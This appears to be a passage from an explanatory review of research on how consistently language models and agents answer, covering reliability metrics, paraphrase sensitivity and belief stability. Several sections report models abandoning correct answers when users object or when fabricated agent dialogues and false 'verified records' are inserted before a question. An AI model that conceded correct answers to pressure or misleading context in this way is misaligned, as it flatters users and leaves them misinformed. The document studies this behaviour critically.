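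The local Llama should have varied less than it did. It ran with a fixed seed and processed one request at a time, so the batch size never changed. The paper does not explain the variation. The software may have stored part of its work on a repeated prompt and reused it, which can also change how it splits up the sums. The description of the set-up may also be unreliable, since it dates the model's release to May 2025, but Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

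Nicholson compared only the wording of the replies, so the study contains no evidence about whether the advice changed or was any good.

### Repeating a whole task

An agent uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in many steps, so a small difference has more chances to grow. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short correct answers that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers ran each GAIA question, and each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors, five times.

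Six of the 15 models are reasoning models, which had to run at their default temperature rather than zero, so some of their variation may come from sampling. Web pages can also change between runs of GAIA, and the simulated customer who talks to the agent in τ-bench may phrase things differently each time, so the results describe the agent together with its environment.

Two common measures of repeated attempts at a task are pass@k, the probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers average both over all the tasks in a benchmark. In the results of Atil and colleagues, "right at least once" is pass@10 and "right every time" is pass^10.

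Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as writing a program that can be tested. When every attempt has to be right, as when an airline handles customers' refunds, pass^k is more suitable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting success on all k attempts because average accuracy measures capability, not reliability.

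Both measures rise with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues wanted one that didn't, so they defined outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.8² = 0.64, and a success rate of 0.1 gives (−0.8)², which is also 0.64.

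| Hypothetical agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |
| 10% chance on every task | 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.64 |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, always fails on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A nearly useless agent can get the same score as a good one, which may seem perverse. Rabanser and colleagues reason that people can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks, and this is a good argument for the score given to the last agent in the table. But the score records only success and failure, so an agent that gets a refund wrong in five different ways would score as perfectly consistent even though its mistakes would be hard to anticipate.

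They also compared the steps that agents took in different runs, using one score for how often each type of action occurs and another for the order of the actions. If an agent searches, reads and answers in one run, and reads, searches and answers in the next, the first score is 1. The second is 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three. The agents scored considerably higher on the types of action than on their order. Order matters if something interrupts a task, because an agent that charges the customer's card before checking the stock can leave a worse problem than one that checks first.

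### What five runs can measure

The true value of p is unknown, so Rabanser and colleagues estimated it from five runs. This makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. The closest possible result, three against two, already scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four against one scores 0.36, and five against none scores 1. These results have probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, so the expected score is

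0.625 × 0.04 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.20.

The expected score from five runs is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true value. The inflation is largest for the least consistent agents and disappears for perfectly consistent ones, so it also shrinks the differences between models. For example, a reported rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would correspond to a true rise from about 0.50 to 0.63. Readers can correct a published score by multiplying it by five, subtracting one and dividing by four.

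This formula corrects one in a February 2026 preprint, which divided the variance of the outcomes on each task by p(1 − p). But for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the variance is itself p(1 − p), apart from a factor that depends on the number of runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored −0.25, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times, and every task with uniform results scored 1. In effect, the formula measured only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The published version thanks four readers for spotting the mistake. It divides instead by 0.25, the largest possible variance, which gives (2p − 1)².

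The corrected version still has the upward bias because it calculates the variance by dividing by the number of runs. The preprint divided by one less than the number of runs, which is the usual way to remove bias from a variance. Using the preprint's variance with the new denominator would give the right score on average, but a task with three successes and two failures would score −0.2.

### Small gains in 24 months

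Rabanser and colleagues defined overall reliability as a combination of consistency, robustness (coping with changed conditions) and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success). They found that over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Confidence became noticeably better calibrated, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

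The finding about consistency is partly a result of how consistency was measured. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 60%. Most people would consider the agent much more dependable, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost zero to 8%, yet its outcome consistency falls from 0.36 to 0.04. As the success rate rises from 20%, the score falls until the rate reaches 50% and returns to 0.36 only at 80%. A flat trend in outcome consistency therefore doesn't mean that newer agents are no better at completing a task every time, which pass^k measures more directly.

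The evidence also covers only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and a single set of surrounding software for each. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026 and already have successors.

### If models were good enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways. They accept that "at the limit" a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. But they call this argument against separate measurement "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

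The possible range of consistency scores narrows well before an agent is perfect. With an average success rate of 90%, outcome consistency must be between 0.64 and 1, and pass^5 between 59% and 90%. An agent with the same 90% chance on every task would score at the low end, and an agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest would score at the high end. At 99%, the ranges are 0.96 to 1 and 95% to 99%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for someone who needs an agent for one fixed job, such as processing refunds. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time at that job, repeated runs can reveal little more about how often it will succeed. At 90%, they can show whether the agent needs checking on every task or on only a tenth of them.

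## Stable answers that fail when the wording or context changes

A model may give the same answer every time it sees one prompt, but almost never give that answer when the question is reworded or preceded by other text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they first showed the model made-up wrong answers attributed to other AI agents, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

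Misleading or distracting text of this kind is called contextual interference. The result is good evidence that a model can give the same answer on every run without holding a firm belief. It is less clear how fragile the model's beliefs are, because the same researchers found much smaller drops in their main tests, and because deferring to other sources is sometimes reasonable.

### A unanimous wrong answer

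Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 0.7. They put a made-up dialogue before each question, in which all the other agents confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer (described in their appendix). They don't give the number of agents, but their illustration has six. In that example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. After reading that six agents had answered "Jacob Palis", it gave that name instead.

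The same model was much more accurate in the main tests. When every agent gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy was 81% on the questions that Xu and colleagues expected to be most robust and 62% on those they expected to be least robust. If each group contained 35% of the questions, as in most of their comparisons, accuracy over the whole set must have been at least 50%, even if the model got the other 30% wrong. Xu and colleagues do not explain why the pilot figure is so much lower. The pilot used more questions (995, compared with roughly 715 in the main tests), and its prompt may have been more forceful. The pilot's 33.8% is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical effect.

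### Scoring the facts around a fact

Xu and colleagues suspected that a model holds on to a fact better if it also knows related facts. To test this, they defined a score called neighbour-consistency belief:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Here p is the share of correct answers when the model answers the target question many times, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for m related questions, called neighbours. The second factor is the geometric mean of p₁ to pₘ.

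For example, a model might always answer the target question correctly and get four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The product of the four rates is 0.072, so the score is its fourth root, 0.52, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. The geometric mean drops sharply when the model does badly on a single neighbour, and it falls to zero if one neighbour has no right answers. The researchers sampled only ten answers per neighbour, so a neighbour that the model gets right 10% of the time would show no right answers in about 35% of samples. The score in this example could therefore fall from 0.52 to zero by chance.

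Despite its name, the score measures accuracy, and it needs an answer key for every neighbour. A model whose answers about a person were false but consistent with each other would score close to zero, although it could get a perfect score on BeliefBank's rule-based measure.

The dataset has 2,000 questions whose answers don't change over time, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences, and sports. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the neighbours, which are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about the right answer. Other models, one with web search, checked the neighbours, and each neighbour stayed in only if at least two of three human experts approved it. Each target question has an average of 7.84 neighbours.

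One question asks which city in Waldo County, Maine, was the starting point of a certain railway. The model always gave the right answer, Belfast. But when Xu and colleagues asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. They then showed it a passage claiming that, according to "verified records", another stop on the line, Burnham Junction, was in Waldo County. The model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

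### Peers and sources

The researchers used two kinds of interference. In the peer test, other agents either gave a wrong answer or stated true facts about the wrong candidate. In the source test, a passage either made false claims that favoured the wrong candidate or stated true facts about it. The passage came from a conspiracy forum, a popular technology blog, or a biography supposedly published in *Nature*.

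They tested four models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then compared the 35% of questions with the highest neighbour scores with the 35% that had the lowest. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy after a single piece of interference:

| Model | Peers, low scores | Peers, high scores | Sources, low scores | Sources, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
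| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

The low-scoring questions lost more accuracy in all eight comparisons, usually by 7 to 11 percentage points. Repeated questioning could not have revealed this difference, because each question in both groups had received thirty identical answers. The high-scoring questions also lost substantial accuracy.

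The score may partly measure how well known a fact is. When Xu and colleagues had a model rate the questions from 1 to 10 for popularity, the median was about 7 in the high-scoring group and 4 in the low-scoring one. The low-scoring questions were also harder. A model has probably read a popular fact in many forms, which could make the model more resistant to interference and better at the neighbouring questions. Comparing equally popular questions would help separate the effect of popularity from whatever else the score measures, but the study does not report such a comparison.

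The accuracy figures also include only samples in which a model gave an answer. The reasoning model Qwen3 Thinking more often declined to answer in the low-scoring group, so the table leaves out some cases in which it abandoned its original answer without adopting the wrong one.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. For Qwen3-30B, it increased the fall in the source test from 14.6% to 33.9% for high-scoring questions and from 24.3% to 40.4% for low-scoring ones. Asking the model to reconsider after it had answered reduced the fall in nearly every case, as did including one agent that gave the right answer alongside five that gave the wrong one. The effect of that one agent resembles Solomon Asch's finding that one dissenter makes people much less likely to conform.

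### Reading stability from internal states

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, also ask how well a belief survives alongside other information, but they measure this from the network's internal states. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief stays probable given any statement that the believer does not reject. Few beliefs would pass such a strict test, so they measure how often a belief passes it. The graded belief stability of a belief P is

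(number of other non-rejected statements x for which the probability of P given x is above a threshold) ÷ (number of other non-rejected statements).

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are four other statements that a model doesn't reject. If the probability of "Oslo is in Norway" is 0.9 given each of the first three, but 0.3 given the fourth, "Oslo is in Sweden", then the stability of "Oslo is in Norway" is 3/4.

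To estimate these probabilities, the researchers used probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal states. The first probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. The training examples for "neither" were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A statement that the probe classes as true counts as one of the model's beliefs, even if it is false. If the probe classes a statement as "neither", the model is taken to suspend judgement on it rather than reject it. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. A second probe takes sentences of the form "Given x, P." and gives the probability of P given x.

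Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Average stability for the typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so the two measures are related but distinct.

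It is less clear what the second probe measures. Nearly all of the statements in a set are about different cities or different drugs, and learning where Surat is should not affect a belief about Oslo. Yet for medicines, the average belief fell to or below the threshold for 29% of the other statements. Genuine conflicts such as Norway and Sweden must be much rarer. The probe also wasn't trained on whether one statement is evidence for another. Its labels depended only on whether each of the two statements was true, false or neither, and whenever x was not false, the right label for "Given x, P." was the label of P. Low stability may therefore often mean that an unrelated sentence changes the probe's reading of P, which could still be useful to know but isn't quite the conflict among beliefs that the definition describes.

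Dies and colleagues advise against reading much into the absolute values of the scores, because a second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but pushed most of the scores towards 1.

They also tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked each model whether the statements were true, and then challenged its answers three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the probability moved more on average for the less stable beliefs.

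This is weaker support than the 83.3% figure might suggest. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. The typical difference was also small, about 1 percentage point for cities and 2 to 3 for the other two subjects. The score counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more sure of its answer could score the same as one that began to doubt it. The study therefore does not show that less stable beliefs are more likely to flip.

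### Belief or deference?

The experimenters know that the other agents are wrong, but the model lacks this information. If it uses their answers as evidence, changing its own may be sensible.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is right to be 95% confident in one of them, which is odds of 19 to 1. If other agents are independently right 80% of the time, each one that disagrees should divide those odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). After one disagreement, the model should still be 83% confident, and after two, 54%. After three, its confidence should be 23%, so it should switch. If it started at 99.9%, it should switch after five. But if the other agents are all copies of one system and make the same mistakes, six of them provide no more evidence than one, and the model should keep its answer.

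A model that gives in to six unanimous agents might still have held a firm belief but trusted the others. This makes the pilot's 33.8% hard to interpret, since the prompt gave the model little basis for judging how reliable or independent the agents were. The drops after a single piece of interference are more worrying, because one dissenting opinion should rarely overturn a well-founded belief.

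Whether a changed answer counts as a failure also depends on the instructions. In the main peer test, Xu and colleagues asked for the model's "own best answer based on your training", so copying the others arguably went against the request. One of their source prompts instead contrasted "widely repeated claims" with what "verified records state". Many people who give a model a document want it to follow the document, even where it differs from what the model learned in training. A company's assistant that ignored the current refund policy in favour of an old one would be stable but useless. Similarly, a model that answers "Burnham Junction" after reading the supposed records may be reporting what they imply, regardless of what it would say without them.

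More authoritative sources lowered accuracy more than unreliable ones, which is some sign that sources were weighted sensibly. A model that merely copied the latest name in its input would probably be affected equally by *Nature* and a conspiracy forum.

A model may have reason to defer to someone who asserts a different answer, but not to change its answer because of an irrelevant fact. In one example, the model always answered correctly that Queen Emma co-founded a hospital in Hawaii. The researchers then showed it another participant's answer, which said that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom. This is true but has no bearing on the hospital, yet the model changed its answer to Queen Victoria. Test versions that add irrelevant facts are therefore better evidence of fragility than those that assert a wrong answer.

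The irrelevant facts may also lower accuracy more than a wrong answer from one agent does. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on low-scoring questions was about 76% when one agent gave a wrong answer, while the combined figure for both versions of the peer test was 70.8%. If the combined figure is an equal average of the two versions, accuracy with the irrelevant facts was about 66%.

Neither study tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. Xu and colleagues started only from right answers and tried to change them, so a model that ignored everything before the question would get a perfect result. Dies and colleagues challenged answers without offering any evidence. They note that "resistance to revision is not always desirable" and that a false belief that withstands all counterevidence would be very stable. A fairer test would also start from wrong answers and supply accurate corrections,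 then check whether the model distinguishes good evidence from bad.

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this fragility through training. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known and trained it to give the same answer regardless of the text before the question. When that text was misleading, the model's accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two other training methods. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to protect wrong information against correction. Because they tested only misleading text, their results cannot show whether the trained model would still accept a true correction.

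### The same question in other words

Rewording a factual question adds no evidence, so a model has no good reason to change its answer. The main difficulties in testing this are checking that the meaning has stayed the same and scoring the answers fairly.

Much of this work goes back to ParaRel, a hand-built set of 328 sentence patterns. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, which covers 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. A model should fill the blank in "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …" with the same name. Paraphrase consistency is the share of pattern pairs for which the model gives the same answer, averaged over the 31 relations in which each subject has only one right answer.

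| System | Accuracy, standard wording | Paraphrase consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| Always gives the relation's most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Of the facts BERT-large got right in the standard wording, it got only about 60% right in every wording, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation. The system in the second row is perfectly consistent without any information about the subject in the question, like a program that always answers "true".

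Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in later studies comes from the scoring. Many researchers used programs that look for an answer in a fixed format or compare the probabilities of the listed options. These programs can mark a right answer wrong because the model expressed it differently. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, and had another model judge whether each answer matched the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 ranged in accuracy from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With another model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

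This is a convincing criticism of the older scoring, and people who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge. But here too, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In the human check, only 73% of questions were right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12. The figure was 86% for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge and 52% on a harder science benchmark. Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. Templates do have little effect on average scores, but they can change whether someone who asks a single question gets the right answer.

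### Worst wording, best wording

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) also used a model as judge, so the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues identified can't easily explain its results. The study reworded the problems as well as the instructions. Eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with each problem given in its original form and in about 20 other versions on average. Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems for which a model solves every version, and best-case accuracy is the share for which it solves at least one.

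Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. Its worst-case accuracy was 38.2% and its best-case accuracy was 99.2%. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between worst-case and best-case accuracy was 74.7 percentage points.

These figures are dramatic largely because there are so many versions. As with a unanimity rate, more attempts mean a lower score. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all of them only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues obtained a more useful figure by testing fewer versions. With all the versions, 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once. One randomly chosen rewording revealed the change in about 30% of those problems, or roughly 20% of all problems.

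Some of that 20% would probably have appeared without any rewording. Thakur and colleagues ran each version once at temperature zero, where answers can still vary, and did not repeat the original prompt to measure that variation. Adding only whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into incorrect ones, which may reflect real sensitivity to layout, ordinary variation between runs, or both.

Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. The most damaging kind, which splits a problem into several smaller questions, made 48.9% of correct answers wrong. In the study's main example, about the thickness of four books, Phi-4's response to such a version was that it did not have enough information. The part of that version printed in the paper contains no measurements, so the response may have been right. A model checked that the rewordings kept their original answers, but no person did. The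 results were similar when other models did the checking.

The researchers also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while some weak models gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that scores 93% has only 7 points to gain. Even when the words of a model's original answer had an average probability of at least 95%, rewording made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 38.1% when the average was below 85%. High confidence under one prompt was a useful but unreliable sign of robustness, as were the 30 matching samples in Xu and colleagues' study.

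### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Some researchers use survey questions to find out what a model "believes" about politics or values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of such questions with three sets that have right answers, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They scored consistency as the share of a question's versions on which a model gave its most common answer.

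| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average of all seven kinds of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Kamal and colleagues emphasise the order of the options, but their scores for reordered options look too low. A model's share of right answers can't exceed its majority share, so 0.485 would mean the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right when the options moved. Small models from the same four families scored 83 to 90% on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' study, and ARC is one of Kamal and colleagues' three factual sets. The scoring may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for. A model that always picked the same option would then look inconsistent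 whenever that option moved from A to C. Kamal and colleagues describe correcting for this when the labels change, but not when the order does.

Excluding option order, the other six kinds of change average 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions. The difference is modest, but it supports Kamal and colleagues' advice not to treat a single answer to a political or value question as a stable belief. They suggest that a model may take small changes in a survey question as cues about how to respond. Opinion questions also lack a right answer that would help keep the model's responses consistent.

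## Questions repeated within one conversation

When someone repeats a question in the same conversation, the model reads its earlier answers along with the new question, so its answers are not independent. Experiments have found that models often abandon right answers when a user merely objects. But several of these experiments challenge only right answers, so they can't distinguish a model that gives in to any objection from one that is usefully open to correction.

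### Probabilities that should not drift

Suppose a model has a 0.60 probability of answering "yes" to a question. If it answers "yes" and that answer stays in view, its probability of saying "yes" again might rise to 0.70. If it answers "no", the probability might fall to 0.45. Before the first answer, the expected value of the next probability is

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60,

which is the same as the present one. A sequence of probabilities with this property is a martingale: given all the answers so far, the expected value of any later probability equals the current probability. Individual answers can move the probability up or down, but nobody can predict the direction in advance.

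The example can continue for another step:

| First two answers | Chance of this pair | Probability that the third is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Yes, no | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| No, yes | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| No, no | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probability of each pair, is again 0.60. The first two answers match 64% of the time. Answers from two fresh sessions, each with a 0.60 probability of "yes", would match only 52% of the time. Repeating a question within one conversation can therefore make a model look more consistent than it would in separate sessions.

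If the probability of "yes" starts at 0.60, then becomes 0.80 after a "yes" and 0.50 after a "no", the expected next probability is 0.68 and the property fails. The model has learned nothing except its own answer, so a predictable rise from 0.60 to 0.68 suggests that one of the two figures misstates its belief. A model can satisfy the property and still be wrong, for example by always giving a false statement a probability of 0.99.

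### A hundred answers in a row

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy this condition when they answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations, but on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. In prompted predictive resampling, the new method, the model writes a long list of answers to a single question, one letter per line. The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B asks for 100 answers. Each new letter depends on those already in the list, and the researchers read the model's probabilities for the options directly at each step.

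On common-sense questions, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers shows the model how uncertain it is, because a mixture of letters implies more doubt than a run of identical ones. They compare the early shift to the warm-up period of a simulation and propose that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't express immediately.

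The accuracy figures make this hard to accept. These are Llama's results on a 100-question general-knowledge test and samples of 200 questions from each of two other sets:

| How the researchers obtained the answer | TinyMMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Long list | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Long list starting with five seed answers | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
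| After tuning, with five seed answers | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The long list without help was 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than asking once. It seems more likely that the unusual prompt changed the answers than that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which would then be considerably less accurate than its first answer. The prompt also tells the model to draw each letter independently of the previous ones. A model that did this would show no drift, so the test partly measures failure to follow instructions.

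The seed answers in the third row are one of two proposed fixes. The researchers ask the question in the ordinary way five times, in separate requests, and put the answers at the start of the list. BeliefBank also showed a model its earlier answers, but to different questions. Seeding reduces the early drift and restores the accuracy. The difference in accuracy between seeded and unseeded lists suggests that seeding changes what the list settles on, on average, although Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The model probably continues the pattern set by the seeds, which come from the ordinary prompt.

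The other fix is to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities match the ones it would give a few answers later. This reduced drift further, and combining it with seeding worked best. Neither fix made the model clearly more accurate than it was when asked each question once in the ordinary way, since differences of a percentage point or so amount to one or two questions. The tuned and seeded model was better calibrated, though. On TinyMMLU, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from about 25 to 16 percentage points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

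### "Are you sure?"

Users are more likely to question an answer than to ask the same question a hundred times. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with eight kinds of follow-up message. The mildest was "Are you sure?" Others expressed disagreement, suggested a particular wrong answer, or claimed that most people disagreed. One was an emotional appeal ("I really trusted you, but now I feel misled"), one was rude, and one came from a self-declared expert. In the last, the user pretended to agree with the model but named a wrong answer.

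The multiple-choice questions covered 44 subjects, and the researchers followed up only when the model's first answer was right. In one experiment, they repeated the same message in every round. In another, they used all eight messages in random order within one conversation.

In one study, each conversation's score was the sum of γⁱ over every round i in which the answer was right, with γ between 0 and 0.5. This range makes each round count for more than all later rounds combined. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the first answer, which counts as round 0, is right. A model that switches to a wrong answer after the first of eight challenges but is right after the other seven scores 1.27. A model that is still right after the first challenge but wrong after the other seven scores 1.40. This ranking makes sense for a user who asks "Are you sure?" once and then acts on the reply, but not for someone who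 continues the conversation.

GPT-4o had the highest score, 1.69, and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, 1.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at first, with 85% of its answers right, but averaged only 63% over the follow-up rounds. GPT-4o fell less, from 78% to an average of 71%. All six models are now well out of date.

The challenges' effect on accuracy is less clear. The formulas for first-answer and follow-up accuracy share a denominator, which suggests that both cover all the questions. In that case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. But the description of the experiment implies that the 71% follow-up accuracy covers only the questions GPT-4o first got right. If so, its accuracy on those questions fell by about 29 points.

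Repeating one message usually had little further effect, while varying the messages caused sharp falls in accuracy for Claude and Qwen. Telling GPT-4o that the user was friendly lowered its average accuracy to 64%. Li and colleagues also added the model's confidence in each earlier answer to the conversation, which raised the average to 75%. They present this as a way to make models more dependable, and it may be, but anything that made the model less likely to change its answers would also have raised accuracy on questions it had first answered correctly.

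### Fifteen models and the climate

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on climate questions that included a similar experiment with newer models. The full report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, covers up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). When nobody argued with them, the models answered neutral questions with 90% accuracy, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026).

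In the experiment on disagreement, the researchers repeatedly challenged right answers from 15 models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (InternetUA, 2026). About 80% of the models' concessions came after the first objection. If each concession changed one right answer to a wrong one, the first objection would account for about 25 to 28 of those points.

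InternetUA reports a range of 31 to 35 points for all 15 models. That is surprisingly narrow, because average follow-up accuracy in *Firm or Fickle?* differed by about 30 points between the best and worst models. The 31 and 35 points may instead be averages for different parts of the experiment.

Every model gave up a right answer and adopted the user's false view at least once. This is a weaker finding than the fall in accuracy, though it sounds more alarming, because a single change was enough for a model to be counted. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out that it doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

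These concessions are harder to excuse than a changed answer about an obscure railway or hospital, because established climate science rests on a great deal of evidence and one user's objection adds almost no new evidence.

### Update, correction or concession

A changed answer is a justified update if the user has supplied new evidence or clarified the question. It is a correction if the model rechecks the question and finds its own mistake. It is a concession to pressure if the model adopts the user's view only because the user insists on it. The boundaries are not sharp, because disagreement from a real expert is some evidence, as is agreement among several independent agents, though a remark like "That is a stupid response!" is not.

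Like Xu and colleagues' tests, *Firm or Fickle?* rewards a model for never changing its answers. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right at first. When asked to think again, the first model keeps all its answers, while the second changes 8 of its 80 right answers and corrects 12 of its 20 wrong ones. A test restricted to the initially right answers would give the first model 100% and the second 90%. Over all 100 questions, though, the second model ends with 84 right answers and the first with 80.

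Researchers need to challenge both right and wrong answers, and they need a control in which the user simply asks again, since some answers would change anyway. Suggesting a specific answer also helps if the suggestion is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model that accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often is conceding to the user, even when it ends up with the right answer. To identify justified changes, researchers have to supply actual evidence and know how much weight it deserves.

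### Do models defend what they are sure of?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, challenged both right and wrong answers, for example by telling the model that its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. All seven models kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so they were not simply giving in at random, but the size of the difference varied a lot between models.

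*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* mainly tests whether models defend confident answers more than unsure ones. It doesn't assume an ideal rate of deference, since the right rate may depend on the task and the user. But it holds that a model should not defer more often when it is more confident.

Pal and colleagues scored the relationship between a model's confidence and how often it keeps its answers, on a scale from −1 to +1. A model gets +1 if it keeps its answers more often at each higher confidence level, and −1 if it keeps them less often at each higher level. The score depends on the direction of these differences, not their size, so a model that kept 30% of its least confident answers and 90% of its most confident ones could get the same score as one that kept 30% and 32%.

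The four sets of questions covered running code, short facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. With confidence taken from token probabilities, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17 on the science questions, well below its average, so a good score on one subject is weak evidence of a good score on another.

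The results also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they used token probabilities, meaning it gave up its most confident answers most readily. When they measured confidence by sampling repeated answers, the same model scored +0.64. Because these two common measures lead to opposite conclusions, it is hard to say whether the model defends its beliefs sensibly.

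Telling the models to stick to answers they were confident in and be flexible about the rest generally helped. When confidence was measured by sampling, this instruction raised Llama's average score from 0.59 to 0.75.

### More evidence, worse estimates

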